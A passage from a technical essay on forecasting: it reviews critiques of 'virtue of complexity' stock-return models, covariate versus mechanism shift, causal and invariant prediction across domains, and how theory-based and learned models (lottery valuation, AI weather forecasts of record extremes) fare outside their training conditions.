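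The results on data from 1926 to 2020 followed this pattern up to 1,000 features per month of training data. The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Their alpha, the average return that exposure to the market does not explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. The strategy cut its position to almost nothing before 14 of 15 recessions. Kelly and colleagues reported the same rise in performance with complexity for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. They also wrote that timing the market in this way nearly doubles the Sharpe ratio of holding shares, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 0.44 that Coqueret and Laguerre cite for holding the market over the same years.

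### Nagel's momentum explanation

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reproduced the main result but argued that the model had learned nothing useful from its 12 months of data. The argument begins with some algebra that applies to any linear regression with more features than cases. The forecast from the smallest exact solution is a weighted average of the returns in the training data:

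forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is the latest month's return and r₁₂ is the oldest. The 12,000 coefficients reduce to 12 weights, which depend on how closely the predictors before each of those returns resemble today's predictors.

With many random Fourier features, the similarity between two months whose predictors are a distance d apart is approximately exp(−γ²d²/2), or exp(−2d²) when γ is 2. Most of the predictors change slowly, so recent months are the most similar to the present and their returns get the largest weights. The result is a momentum strategy, which invests more after the market has risen.

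The formula also makes the strategy respond to volatility in the predictors. Suppose the predictors' values one and two months ago are 0.3 and 0.6 away from today's, which gives similarities of 0.84 and 0.49. If the predictors become twice as volatile, the distances double and the similarities fall to 0.49 and 0.06, so the strategy takes a smaller position. Nagel attributes the retreats before recessions to this mechanism rather than to foresight.

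Ordinary least squares also produces forecasts as weighted sums of past outcomes, so this property alone is not a flaw in the complex model. With decades of data, the model would average the returns that followed earlier periods resembling the present, which is a reasonable way to learn. With only 12 months of data, it has little to average except recent returns.

Nagel tested this explanation with a simple momentum rule. It gives the last 12 returns weights that decline steadily from 12/78 to 1/78, and divides the result by the average variance of the predictors. The table compares the two strategies by their information ratio, which is alpha divided by the volatility of the part of returns that the market does not explain. The t-statistics are in brackets.

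| Data | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Returns altered so that they reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Predictors scrambled | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

On the actual data, the simple rule did better than the large model. After controlling for the rule, the large model's alpha fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Both strategies made almost all their gains before the 1970s.

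For the second row, Nagel added an artificial series to the returns, so that lower returns tended to follow a high one over the next two months. A method that learned from the data should have produced a strategy that traded on reversals, or at least stopped trading on momentum. The large model's strategy still traded on momentum, and its alpha turned negative. The negative alpha is only marginally significant, but even an alpha of zero would have been evidence against the claim that the model learns.

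For the third row, Nagel randomly flipped the sign of each predictor's monthly surprises. This destroys much of the information in the predictors but preserves their slow movement and changing volatility. The large model did almost as well as before. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) had run a similar test using artificial predictors with constant volatility, and the large model failed. Nagel replies that constant volatility removes the volatility timing, so the strategy should fail on such data whether or not it learns.

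Nagel also calculated how well a large model could do under the assumptions in Kelly and colleagues' numerical examples. With 12,000 uncorrelated features and 12 months of data, the best achievable annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.02, compared with the roughly 0.3 they found without a penalty. Even if returns contained no noise, it would be only about 0.1, because 12 observations provide information about only 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the coefficients could lie. Real features built from 15 variables are highly correlated, so there may be fewer directions to learn. But the variables also move slowly, which Nagel argues makes 12 months of data even less informative.

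Nagel expects that large, well-regularised models will often beat small ones that omit relevant predictors. Related models that choose among individual shares did better with 360 months of training data than with 12, which Nagel takes as a sign of real learning. The models that time the whole market, however, did best with the 12-month window.

### Averaging, intercepts and the historical average

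Other critics examined how Kelly and colleagues compared small and large models. Kelly and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random features, calculated the performance of each, and averaged the results. An investor could instead average the 1,000 forecasts and trade on the average. According to Nagel, Daniel Buncic did this in *Simplified* (2025) and found that performance no longer rose with complexity. Forecasts from small models depend more on the random draw, so averaging improves them more.

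Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. For example, an average of 1,000 models with 12 features each uses 12,000 features in total. This is a fair point, but it means an investor can get the benefit of complexity without fitting a single large regression.

The original regressions also had no intercept, so the ridge penalty shrank their forecasts towards zero rather than towards the average return in the training window. Coqueret and Laguerre report that in Buncic's analysis, adding an intercept reversed the pattern, so that performance fell as complexity rose. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean lecture slides, Kelly and Malamud defend the omission by arguing that it stops the model from simply learning momentum.

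In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) included an intercept and compared the large model with a forecast equal to the average return of the past 12 months. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios, with returns scaled by their recent volatility.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
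| Average of the past 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 features, cross-validated penalty | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The unpenalised strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the 12-month average in the first period, 0.91 in the second and 0.86 overall. After allowing for that average, the large model had no significant alpha in any period. In 48 per cent of months, cross-validation selected the heaviest available penalty, a penalty that makes the model ignore its predictors almost entirely. Elmore and Strauss (2025) similarly found a correlation of 97.5 per cent between the 12-month average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised model.

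Guo and colleagues point out that error can fall with model size even when there is nothing to learn. If the true coefficients are all zero, the earlier formula for error above the interpolation threshold reduces to σ²/(P/T − 1). With a noise variance of 1, the excess error is 1 when there are twice as many features as months, 0.11 with ten times as many, and 0.001 with 1,000 times as many. The larger model predicts better because its forecasts stay closer to the average. A second descent in error therefore does not by itself show that a large model has found a signal.

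These results don't rule out a small contribution from the predictors. Over the whole period, the large model's alpha beyond the 12-month average was positive, with a t-statistic of 1.5. An intercept also pulls the forecasts towards the average by construction, so some of the high correlation comes from the change Guo and colleagues made to the model.

Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. In their reply, they distinguish nominal from effective complexity. The most natural reading is that nominal complexity is the number of features per observation and effective complexity is how flexible the model is after shrinkage, much like the effective number of parameters.

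This distinction explains why 12,000 coefficients need not ruin a forecast based on 12 months. But it also weakens the claim that complexity itself helps, because a linear model fitted to 12 cases has at most 12 effective parameters, however many features it uses.

### When the relation drifts

The theorem also assumes that the relation between predictors and returns stays the same after fitting. Coqueret and Laguerre worked out what happens if it changes, which is a mechanism shift. Let c = P/T, let r² be the strength of the new relation, and let D be the sum of squared changes in the coefficients. If the features are uncorrelated and the model includes all the relevant ones, the excess error is

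σ²c / (1 − c) + D when c < 1

σ² / (c − 1) + D/c + r²(1 − 1/c) when c > 1

When D = 0, these formulas reduce to those in the previous section. The table keeps that section's noise variance of 1 and signal strength of 5. In the last column, the new coefficients are as strong as the old ones but unrelated to them, so D = 10.

| Features per month of data | Excess error, no drift | Excess error, complete drift |
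|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 8.50 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 5.61 |

Drift reverses the ranking of the models. The largest model now has the lowest error, but only because its forecasts are closest to zero. Ignoring the predictors would give an even lower error of 5. Drift also reduces the strategy's expected return, which is proportional to the overlap between the old and new coefficients. The expected return halves if every coefficient halves, and it is zero at any model size if the new coefficients are unrelated to the old ones.

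Coqueret and Laguerre then reran the market-timing strategy with 600 features and 12-month windows. With γ = 2 and a mild penalty, it earned an average of 7.2 per cent a month in 2005–2019 but only 0.5 per cent in 1975–1989. Both figures reflect enormous positions, and the strategy's volatility over the full sample exceeded 100 per cent a year. An analyst in 1974 who looked at past performance would probably have chosen γ = 1 and hoped for about 5 per cent a month, but would have earned less than 1 per cent a month over the next 15 years.

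They attribute this instability to drift, and found much higher profits in simulated data where the relation stayed the same. But they generated those data from the fitted model's own coefficients, which guaranteed that the simulated returns would be predictable. If Nagel is right, the good and bad periods may simply reflect whether momentum was profitable at the time.

### Predictability that nobody can find

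Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that poor forecasts can conceal a strong signal. They measure forecasts by R², the share of the variation in returns that a model explains on new data, which is negative if the model does worse than forecasting zero. A model that fits noise should do worse by an amount L, which the researchers can calculate from the features alone. If it does less badly than that, some signal must have offset the damage. The true predictability is then at least

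(R² + L) / (1 + L)

For example, if L = 1, a model fitted to pure noise should have an R² of about −1. If the model's R² on the actual data is −0.5, at least 25 per cent of the variation is predictable in principle.

Chen and colleagues trained models on data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. Their bound on the predictability of monthly market returns was about 20 per cent or more, although their best models achieved only 1 to 2 per cent. For some other series, the bound was close to what a model could achieve. For changes in the Treasury bill rate, for instance, the bound was 10 per cent, and one model reached it.

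A monthly R² of 20 per cent would be extraordinary. By the paper's formula, an investor who knew the true relation could earn an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, more than three times the market's. The estimate also depends heavily on noise having the same variance throughout. If L = 1 and the noise variance were 20 per cent lower in the training period than in the test period, completely unpredictable returns would have an R² of −0.8, and the formula would give a predictability of 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues rescale the data to prevent this, and the method worked in their simulations with changing volatility. But they also report the highest bound across many model sizes, so the stated 95 per cent confidence is too high. With a different type of feature, the bound for market returns was 9 per cent.

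Even if the bound is right, it does not support the original strategy. Chen and colleagues agree with Nagel that a finite sample can prevent any model from learning most of a complex relation. If hundreds of months are too few to uncover the signal, 12 months were probably too few.

### Separating learning from momentum

Kelly and colleagues have given conditions under which adding features improves a timing strategy, and Nagel accepts that large models can predict well when properly regularised. The dispute is now over whether the 12-month model learned anything from its predictors. The evidence currently favours the critics, because a simple momentum rule performs at least as well as the model, and scrambling the predictors hardly affects its performance.

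New market data will not settle the dispute soon. The t-statistic of a strategy's alpha is roughly its information ratio times the square root of the number of years. In Nagel's tests, the large model had an information ratio of 0.10 after allowing for the simple rule, so the t-statistic would take about 400 years to reach 2. It would be faster to repeat Nagel's tests on the foreign shares, bonds and currencies where Kelly and colleagues report the same pattern. There would be strong evidence of learning if the large model beat the simple rule there and lost its advantage when the predictors were scrambled but kept their volatility.

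The claim about hidden predictability would be easier to confirm. A model that captured 20 per cent of the variation in monthly returns would have a Sharpe ratio high enough to reach a t-statistic of 2 in less than two years of new data. Failing to find such a model would be less informative, because Chen and colleagues expect the relation to be very hard to learn.

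## What each tradition assumes will stay the same

Every prediction depends on something staying the same between the data used to build the model and the cases it is applied to. If the relation between predictors and returns drifts, for example, old data can mislead a forecaster whatever the size of the model. The two traditions differ in what they assume will stay the same. Data-driven modellers assume that training cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same joint distribution of inputs and outcomes (the i.i.d. assumption), so their guarantees cover only new cases from that distribution. Theory-driven modellers assume that the mechanism behind the outcome, including its parameters, holds even when inputs or policies change.

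The joint distribution is a product of two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes how often each input x occurs, and p(y | x) describes how the outcome y varies for a given input. A covariate shift changes only p(x), while a mechanism shift changes p(y | x). A lender has a covariate shift if its customers become younger, and a mechanism shift if customers of the same age and income start to default more often. Either shift breaks the data-driven assumption, but a covariate shift leaves the theory-driven assumption intact.

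### An input outside the training range

Suppose every training input x lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome is exactly 2x. With plenty of data, a nearest-neighbour rule and a fitted straight line predict almost equally well anywhere in this range. At x = 1.5, the nearest training case is at about x = 1, so the neighbour rule predicts about 2, while the line predicts 3. The line is right if the relation continues, but the neighbour rule is right if the outcome levels off at 2, as a factory's output does at full capacity.

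Data from inside the range can't show whether the relationship stays linear outside it, because the training and held-out cases would be the same either way. An engineer who knows the factory's capacity can work this out. Simplicity alone doesn't make the straight line safer, since it extrapolates correctly only if the relationship stays linear.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, a 2026 paper, points out that the usual measure of mechanism shift is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the training range. In the example, the training distribution contains no outcomes at x = 1.5, so there is nothing to compare the new outcomes with. Anyone who calls this a pure covariate shift is assuming that the relation continues in a particular way.

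Now suppose the inputs stay between 0 and 1 but the relation becomes 2x + 1. At x = 0.5 both methods predict 1, but the outcome is 2. Both fail until the modeller refits them, though theory can reduce the number of new cases this takes. If the modeller knows that only the intercept has changed, one new noise-free case is enough to correct the line everywhere, whereas the neighbour rule needs new cases across the whole range.

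### Data-driven remedies

When only the inputs change, modellers can reweight the old cases so that they resemble the new ones. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If 80 per cent of the training cases are young and 20 per cent old, and these proportions are reversed in the new population, each young case gets a weight of 0.25 and each old case a weight of 4. The modeller needs inputs from the new population but no outcomes, and can estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from new ones.

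Reweighting increases variance because a few cases get large weights. In this example, a weighted average of 100 cases is about as precise as an ordinary average of 31. Reweighting also requires that every kind of new input occurs in the training data, so it cannot help at x = 1.5. It may be unnecessary if the model is flexible enough to predict accurately for both age groups.

The main assumption is that p(y | x) stays the same. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this assumption on 680 psychology studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, education and political ideology. The resulting prediction intervals missed the actual results too often, so the recorded characteristics did not account for all the differences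 between sites.

However, the remaining mechanism shift was often smaller than the covariate shift when Jin and colleagues measured both on a standard scale. Intervals that relied on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than those that allowed for the worst case. The researchers limit the finding to settings like these, where every site tries to run the same study. It may not hold if one site recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people.

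Refitting on recent data can deal with a mechanism shift if the modeller has outcomes from after the change and the new relation lasts. The difficulty is deciding how much old data to keep. Suppose a modeller wants to estimate an average outcome, the noise variance is 1, and the modeller has 24 months of data from before a change and 12 from after it. Using only the recent months gives an expected squared error of 0.083. Using all 36 months cuts the variance to 0.028 but adds bias. If the average has moved by 0.5, the total error rises to 0.139, so including the old data makes the estimate worse. If it has moved by only 0.2, the total error is 0.046, so the old data are worth keeping.

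Modellers can also train on many domains, such as several hospitals or states, in the hope that whatever works in all of them will work in the next one. This assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains in much the same way as they differ from one another. Suppose 90 per cent of the cases come from a domain where the outcome is 2x and 10 per cent from one where it is 2x + 1. An ordinary fit that ignores the domain gives 2x + 0.1, with squared errors of 0.01 in the first domain and 0.81 in the second. A robust method that minimises the error in the worst domain gives 2x + 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 in both. The robust fit is better for someone who may have to work in either domain, but it still predicts badly in a third domain where the outcome is 2x + 3.

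Results on real data have been disappointing. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, including methods designed for training on many domains. None consistently beat standard collections of decision trees. The robust methods tended to narrow the gap in accuracy between old and new domains by doing worse in the old ones, much as in the example.

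### Searching for relations that hold across domains

Another approach is to use several domains to find which relations are stable. Suppose the severity of an illness equals a patient's exposure to a toxin plus noise, and a test reading equals the severity plus separate noise. Exposure and both noise terms have variance 1. Exposure alone predicts severity with an expected squared error of 1. The best prediction from both exposure and the reading gives each a weight of one half and has an error of 0.5, even though the reading is an effect of the illness.

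Now a new hospital uses the same formula with a less sensitive instrument. If the instrument responds half as strongly to severity, the error of the two-variable model rises to 0.88. If it does not respond at all, the error is 1.5. The error from exposure alone stays at 1 throughout. A model that uses only causes therefore limits the damage from large changes elsewhere in the system, but its predictions are less accurate when the changes are small. Here the exposure-only model is more accurate only if the instrument loses more than 60 per cent of its sensitivity.

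Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed a method for finding an outcome's direct causes. It assumes that the outcome's relation to all its direct causes stays the same when something changes the other variables. They connect this to Haavelmo's idea of autonomy. The method tries every possible set of predictors and tests whether the regression on that set has the same coefficients and residual variance in all domains. It reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

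The table applies this to two hospitals. In the second, the instrument is half as sensitive and exposure has a variance of 4 instead of 1.

| Predictors | First hospital | Second hospital | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of severity 2 | Variance of severity 5 | No |
| Exposure | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| Reading | Coefficient 0.67 | Coefficient 1.11 | No |
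| Exposure and reading | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | Coefficients 0.8 and 0.4 | No |

With enough data to detect these differences, the method reports exposure as a cause. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5 per cent of the time, the true set of causes has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing. The method reports only variables that appear in every passing set, so when the true set passes, every reported variable is a true cause.

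The method can still miss real causes, because the guarantee only protects against false ones. If exposure had the same variance in both hospitals, the distribution of severity would also be the same, so the set with no predictors would pass and the method would identify no causes. It never identifies a cause from a single domain. The basic version also assumes that no change between domains acts directly on the outcome and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes. Checking every set takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidate predictors give about a million sets.

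### Whether causal predictors travel better

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the general claim in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from TableShift. Each involved a change of domain, such as a different region or type of hospital admission. They used earlier research to sort each task's features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. The wider group of arguably causal features also included those with uncertain or two-way effects.

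For diabetes, the causal features included education and former smoking, and the arguably causal features also included obesity and diet. High blood pressure was anti-causal, meaning diabetes causes it. Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, tuned them on data from the old domains, and compared their accuracy in the new ones.

Models with all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, in both old and new domains. Their accuracy fell significantly less than the causal models' accuracy in seven tasks. The causal models lost less accuracy in only one task, hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the more common outcome. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

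Part of the reason is that the causal models had much less information, as the feature counts for five of the tasks show.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the more common outcome. The arguably causal features are a fairer test of the theory, but in 15 tasks the models using them lost about as much accuracy between domains as the models using the full set. They were no more stable in practice and did not predict better.

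Methods that search for causes automatically did not help. Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one of them. Newer methods that learn stable relations from several domains did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Subsets of features clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether pupils answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause.

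Nastl and Hardt do not think their results contradict the theory. The theory guarantees low worst-case error under arbitrarily large changes in the inputs, and only if the model includes all the direct causes. They consider these assumptions unrealistic for their data. They also observe that if domains are only reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all. Under such a pure covariate shift, a modeller has no reason to drop any useful feature.

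Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examining three of the tasks where the causal models did worst. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as race in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified features or lacked data on hidden variables that affect the outcome. In the researchers' own simulation, a causal model performed best after the effect of the other features reversed.

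This defends the theory but leaves much of the practical objection unanswered. The simulation shows what happens when non-causal features become misleading, which neither side disputes. A modeller who picks features before entering a new domain cannot check which relations will shift there. If theorists may reclassify a feature as non-causal once its relation has changed, no experiment of this kind could count against their theory. Nastl and Hardt add that social scientists do not expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes, for example, improved results in Tennessee but much less in California.

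Causal knowledge may be more useful when combined with a few outcomes from the new domain. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study a modeller who has plenty of old data and several candidate models, each based on features that might be stable. For example, one model for predicting skin cancer might use only its causes, while another adds a symptom whose relation to the disease may differ between the two populations. The modeller uses the few outcomes from the new domain to choose between the models.

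For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in expected squared error between the candidates in the new domain, so a difference a tenth as large requires about ten times as many cases. Large shifts between domains tend to create large differences in error, so causal knowledge helps most when the domains are very different. When the differences in error are too small, no method can reliably benefit from the candidates.

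### Which kind of shift is commoner in tables

The right remedy depends on which kind of shift a modeller is likely to meet. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied changes of place and time in census and traffic data. They separated the two kinds of shift by comparing old and new domains on inputs common in both, where any remaining loss of accuracy must come from the mechanism. Mechanism shift was the main cause in at least 80 per cent of the 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than eight points.

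The table gives their main examples. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy in the old domain predicts its accuracy in the new one, across 22 methods with many settings each.

| Outcome and change of domain | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to mechanism shift | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
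| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages. After that shift, and after the change from 2010 to 2017, models that did well on old data mostly did well on new data too. After large mechanism shifts, accuracy on held-out data from the old domain was a poor guide to choosing a model. The group later enlarged the study to 172 pairs and 45 methods. In the 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues again found that mechanism shifts were the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

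In TableShift, by contrast, Gardner and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy was correlated with changes in how common each outcome was, at about 0.7, but not clearly with their direct measures of covariate or mechanism shift. An exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift explained the remaining loss. The correlation doesn't show which kind of shift caused the loss, because either can make an outcome more common.

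The studies also selected their cases differently. Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large fall in accuracy, whereas TableShift includes an income task in which accuracy fell by 1.25 points between regions. Mechanism shifts may therefore be more common among large falls in accuracy than among domain changes in general.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause many of the mechanism shifts. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x + u, where u is unrecorded. If u averages 0 in the old domain and 1 in the new one, the relation between the recorded variables changes from 2x to 2x + 1, although the full mechanism has not changed. If u were recorded, this would be a covariate shift. The fitted Phillips curve likewise moved because it left out expected inflation. A modeller can use theory to identify which variable to record, but a theory-driven model that omits that variable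 fails like any other.

When the missing variable is unknown or too expensive to measure, the modeller needs outcomes from the new domain. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, a 2024 paper that covers 7,650 shifts between locations, warns that the old data may be of little use for learning how inputs relate to outcomes in the new domain. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting new outcomes where this relation has changed most. They fit a model to each domain and look for inputs where the two models' predictions differ. Between California and Puerto Rico, the differences were largest for graduates working in management, business and education, so a survey with a limited budget could start with them.

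## How both kinds of model fare outside their training conditions

Most studies of domain shift so far compare one general-purpose learner with another. Even Nastl and Hardt's causal models used subject knowledge only to choose the features, and learned the form of the relation from data. Comparing theory-driven with data-driven models requires a theory that fixes the equation in advance and test data from conditions new to both models. Researchers have now made such comparisons for lotteries, weather and rivers, and neither kind of model did better in all of them.

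### New people and new lotteries

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 44 subject pools, or groups of participants, on how people value lotteries. Thirty of the pools came from one study of 30 countries, and the rest from 13 other papers. The outcomes are certainty equivalents, as in the earlier tests of prospect theory. A pool contains about 2,750 answers on average.

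The researchers compared two theories with two general-purpose learners. Expected utility theory has one parameter here, which sets how curved the value of money is. Prospect theory has the three parameters described earlier and a fourth that allows a different curve for losses. The learners were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases each prediction mainly on the training lotteries most similar to the new one.

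In tenfold cross-validation within each pool, each learner had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times the forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted every model to one pool and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. They summarised each model by the 5th and 95th percentiles of its errors. If the pools are random draws from a wider population of pools, the error in a new pool falls between these values with probability of at least 0.9 × 43/45, or 86 per cent. The 95th percentile was about twice as high for the learners as for the theories. The ranges overlapped, so the theories were not more accurate every time, but the forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's and rarely much lower.

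Overfitting does not seem to explain why forests predict poorly outside the pool they were trained on. A forest could learn that people in one pool like prizes containing a lucky digit, which would improve its predictions for that pool but worsen them for others. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country study, where participants in 29 countries valued the same 28 lotteries and those in the other country valued 24 of them. When the models trained on one country and predicted another, the two kinds of model had almost indistinguishable ranges of error. The data-driven models were as flexible as before and could still pick up local quirks, so overfitting should have hurt their predictions here too.

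The researchers next treated each of the 24 shared lotteries as its own domain, so a model had to learn from people's answers to one lottery and predict their answers to another. The participants were the same throughout, yet the theories' advantage was larger than in the original comparison. Prospect theory's low restrictiveness score showed that it is also a flexible model for lotteries with two prizes, so the theories and learners differed less in flexibility than one might expect from their labels.

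The learners were therefore weak mainly at predicting answers to unfamiliar lotteries. Andrews and colleagues give the example of a person who values a 50 per cent chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory, fitted to that one answer, predicts a little under $11 for a lottery that pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise. A decision tree predicts $3, the only answer in its training data. If the true answer is $11, the tree's squared error is 64 and the theory's is close to zero. For a second person who values the original lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1.

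The theories' advantage may come partly from how they treat scale. For lotteries with only gains, both theories (in the forms used here) imply that multiplying the prizes by ten multiplies the certainty equivalent by ten. A forest averages answers from its training data, so it cannot predict more than the highest of them. For a lottery unlike any in the training data, kernel regression predicts a value close to zero. An analyst could build the scale rule into a forest by having it predict the certainty equivalent as a share of the larger prize. Andrews and colleagues left the study of learners with theory-based inputs to future work, so we don't know how much of the gap this would close.

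The forest's error relative to prospect theory's also depended heavily on the training pool. In three pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. After training on one of these, the forest had an average error 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times for all other pairs. The three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs. Because the 95th percentile depends on the worst 95 or so, these pools may explain much of the doubling in the upper values. The forest still did worse on average in the other pairs, nearly half of which come from the 30-country study, where the two kinds of model were about equal, so the three pools do not explain all of the theories' advantage.

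Tuning the learners by cross-validation within the training pool gave larger errors in other pools than leaving them at their default settings, so held-out data from the training pool were again a poor guide to performance in other pools. Training on three pools instead of one helped, and narrowed the gap between the learners and the theories.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a different kind of test because the theory is much stronger. Physics-based models solve equations for how air moves and exchanges heat. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these networks (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with the high-resolution physical forecast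 of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

A value counted as a record if it went beyond anything observed at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most or all of the networks' training data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one place at one time, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands, and the number of independent events is far smaller.

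Across all the forecasts for 2020, the networks were mostly more accurate than the physical forecast. All three had lower errors for wind at nearly every lead time (the interval between the forecast and the weather it predicts), and GraphCast and FuXi had lower errors for temperature at most lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, the physical forecast was more accurate at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

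When the weather broke a record, the networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin, as they would if the forecasts levelled off near the old maximum. For example, a forecast stuck at an old record of 38 degrees misses by 1 degree when the temperature reaches 39 and by 4 degrees when it reaches 42. The physical model's errors grew much less, and for cold records they hardly grew at all. The networks also forecast too few records.

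All three networks date from 2022 and 2023 and give a single forecast instead of a range. Their training minimises squared error, which pulls the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If the old record is 35 degrees, and today's conditions imply a 20 per cent chance of 36 degrees tomorrow and an 80 per cent chance of 30, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 31.2 degrees. That is 4.8 degrees too low when the record is broken.

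Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken also rewards exaggeration. Someone who always predicted 36 degrees in these conditions would be exactly right on every record day, but would have an average squared error of 28.8 over all days, compared with 5.76 for the forecast of 31.2. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and also measured false alarms. The physical model still identified records more accurately, so the dilemma cannot account for their whole result.

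In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) asked how much information the forecasts contain. If record heat often follows a forecast of 31 degrees, that forecast is a useful warning even though the number is too low. They converted each model's forecasts for 2020 into probabilities, based on the weather that followed similar forecasts from the same model. They then scored the probabilities on extremes, penalising false alarms. On monthly records, GraphCast now beat the physical model for every variable and lead time they considered.

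This result is about potential accuracy, because the conversion used the weather of 2020 itself, so nobody could have issued those forecasts at the time. When Biegert and colleagues instead fitted the conversion for Pangu-Weather and the physical model to 2018 and 2019, the ranking mostly held for one-in-a-hundred extremes. For rarer events, the scores generally fell further short of their potential. They also mention parallel work on records in 2022, in which the physical model still did best at short lead times by this measure but was no longer consistently the best.

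Newer networks avoid the problem of the single forecast by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. Zhang and colleagues expected these networks to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, since they learn from the same historical data. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, on heat over land in 2022. The table compares them with the European Centre's physical ensemble. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

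| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physical model with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

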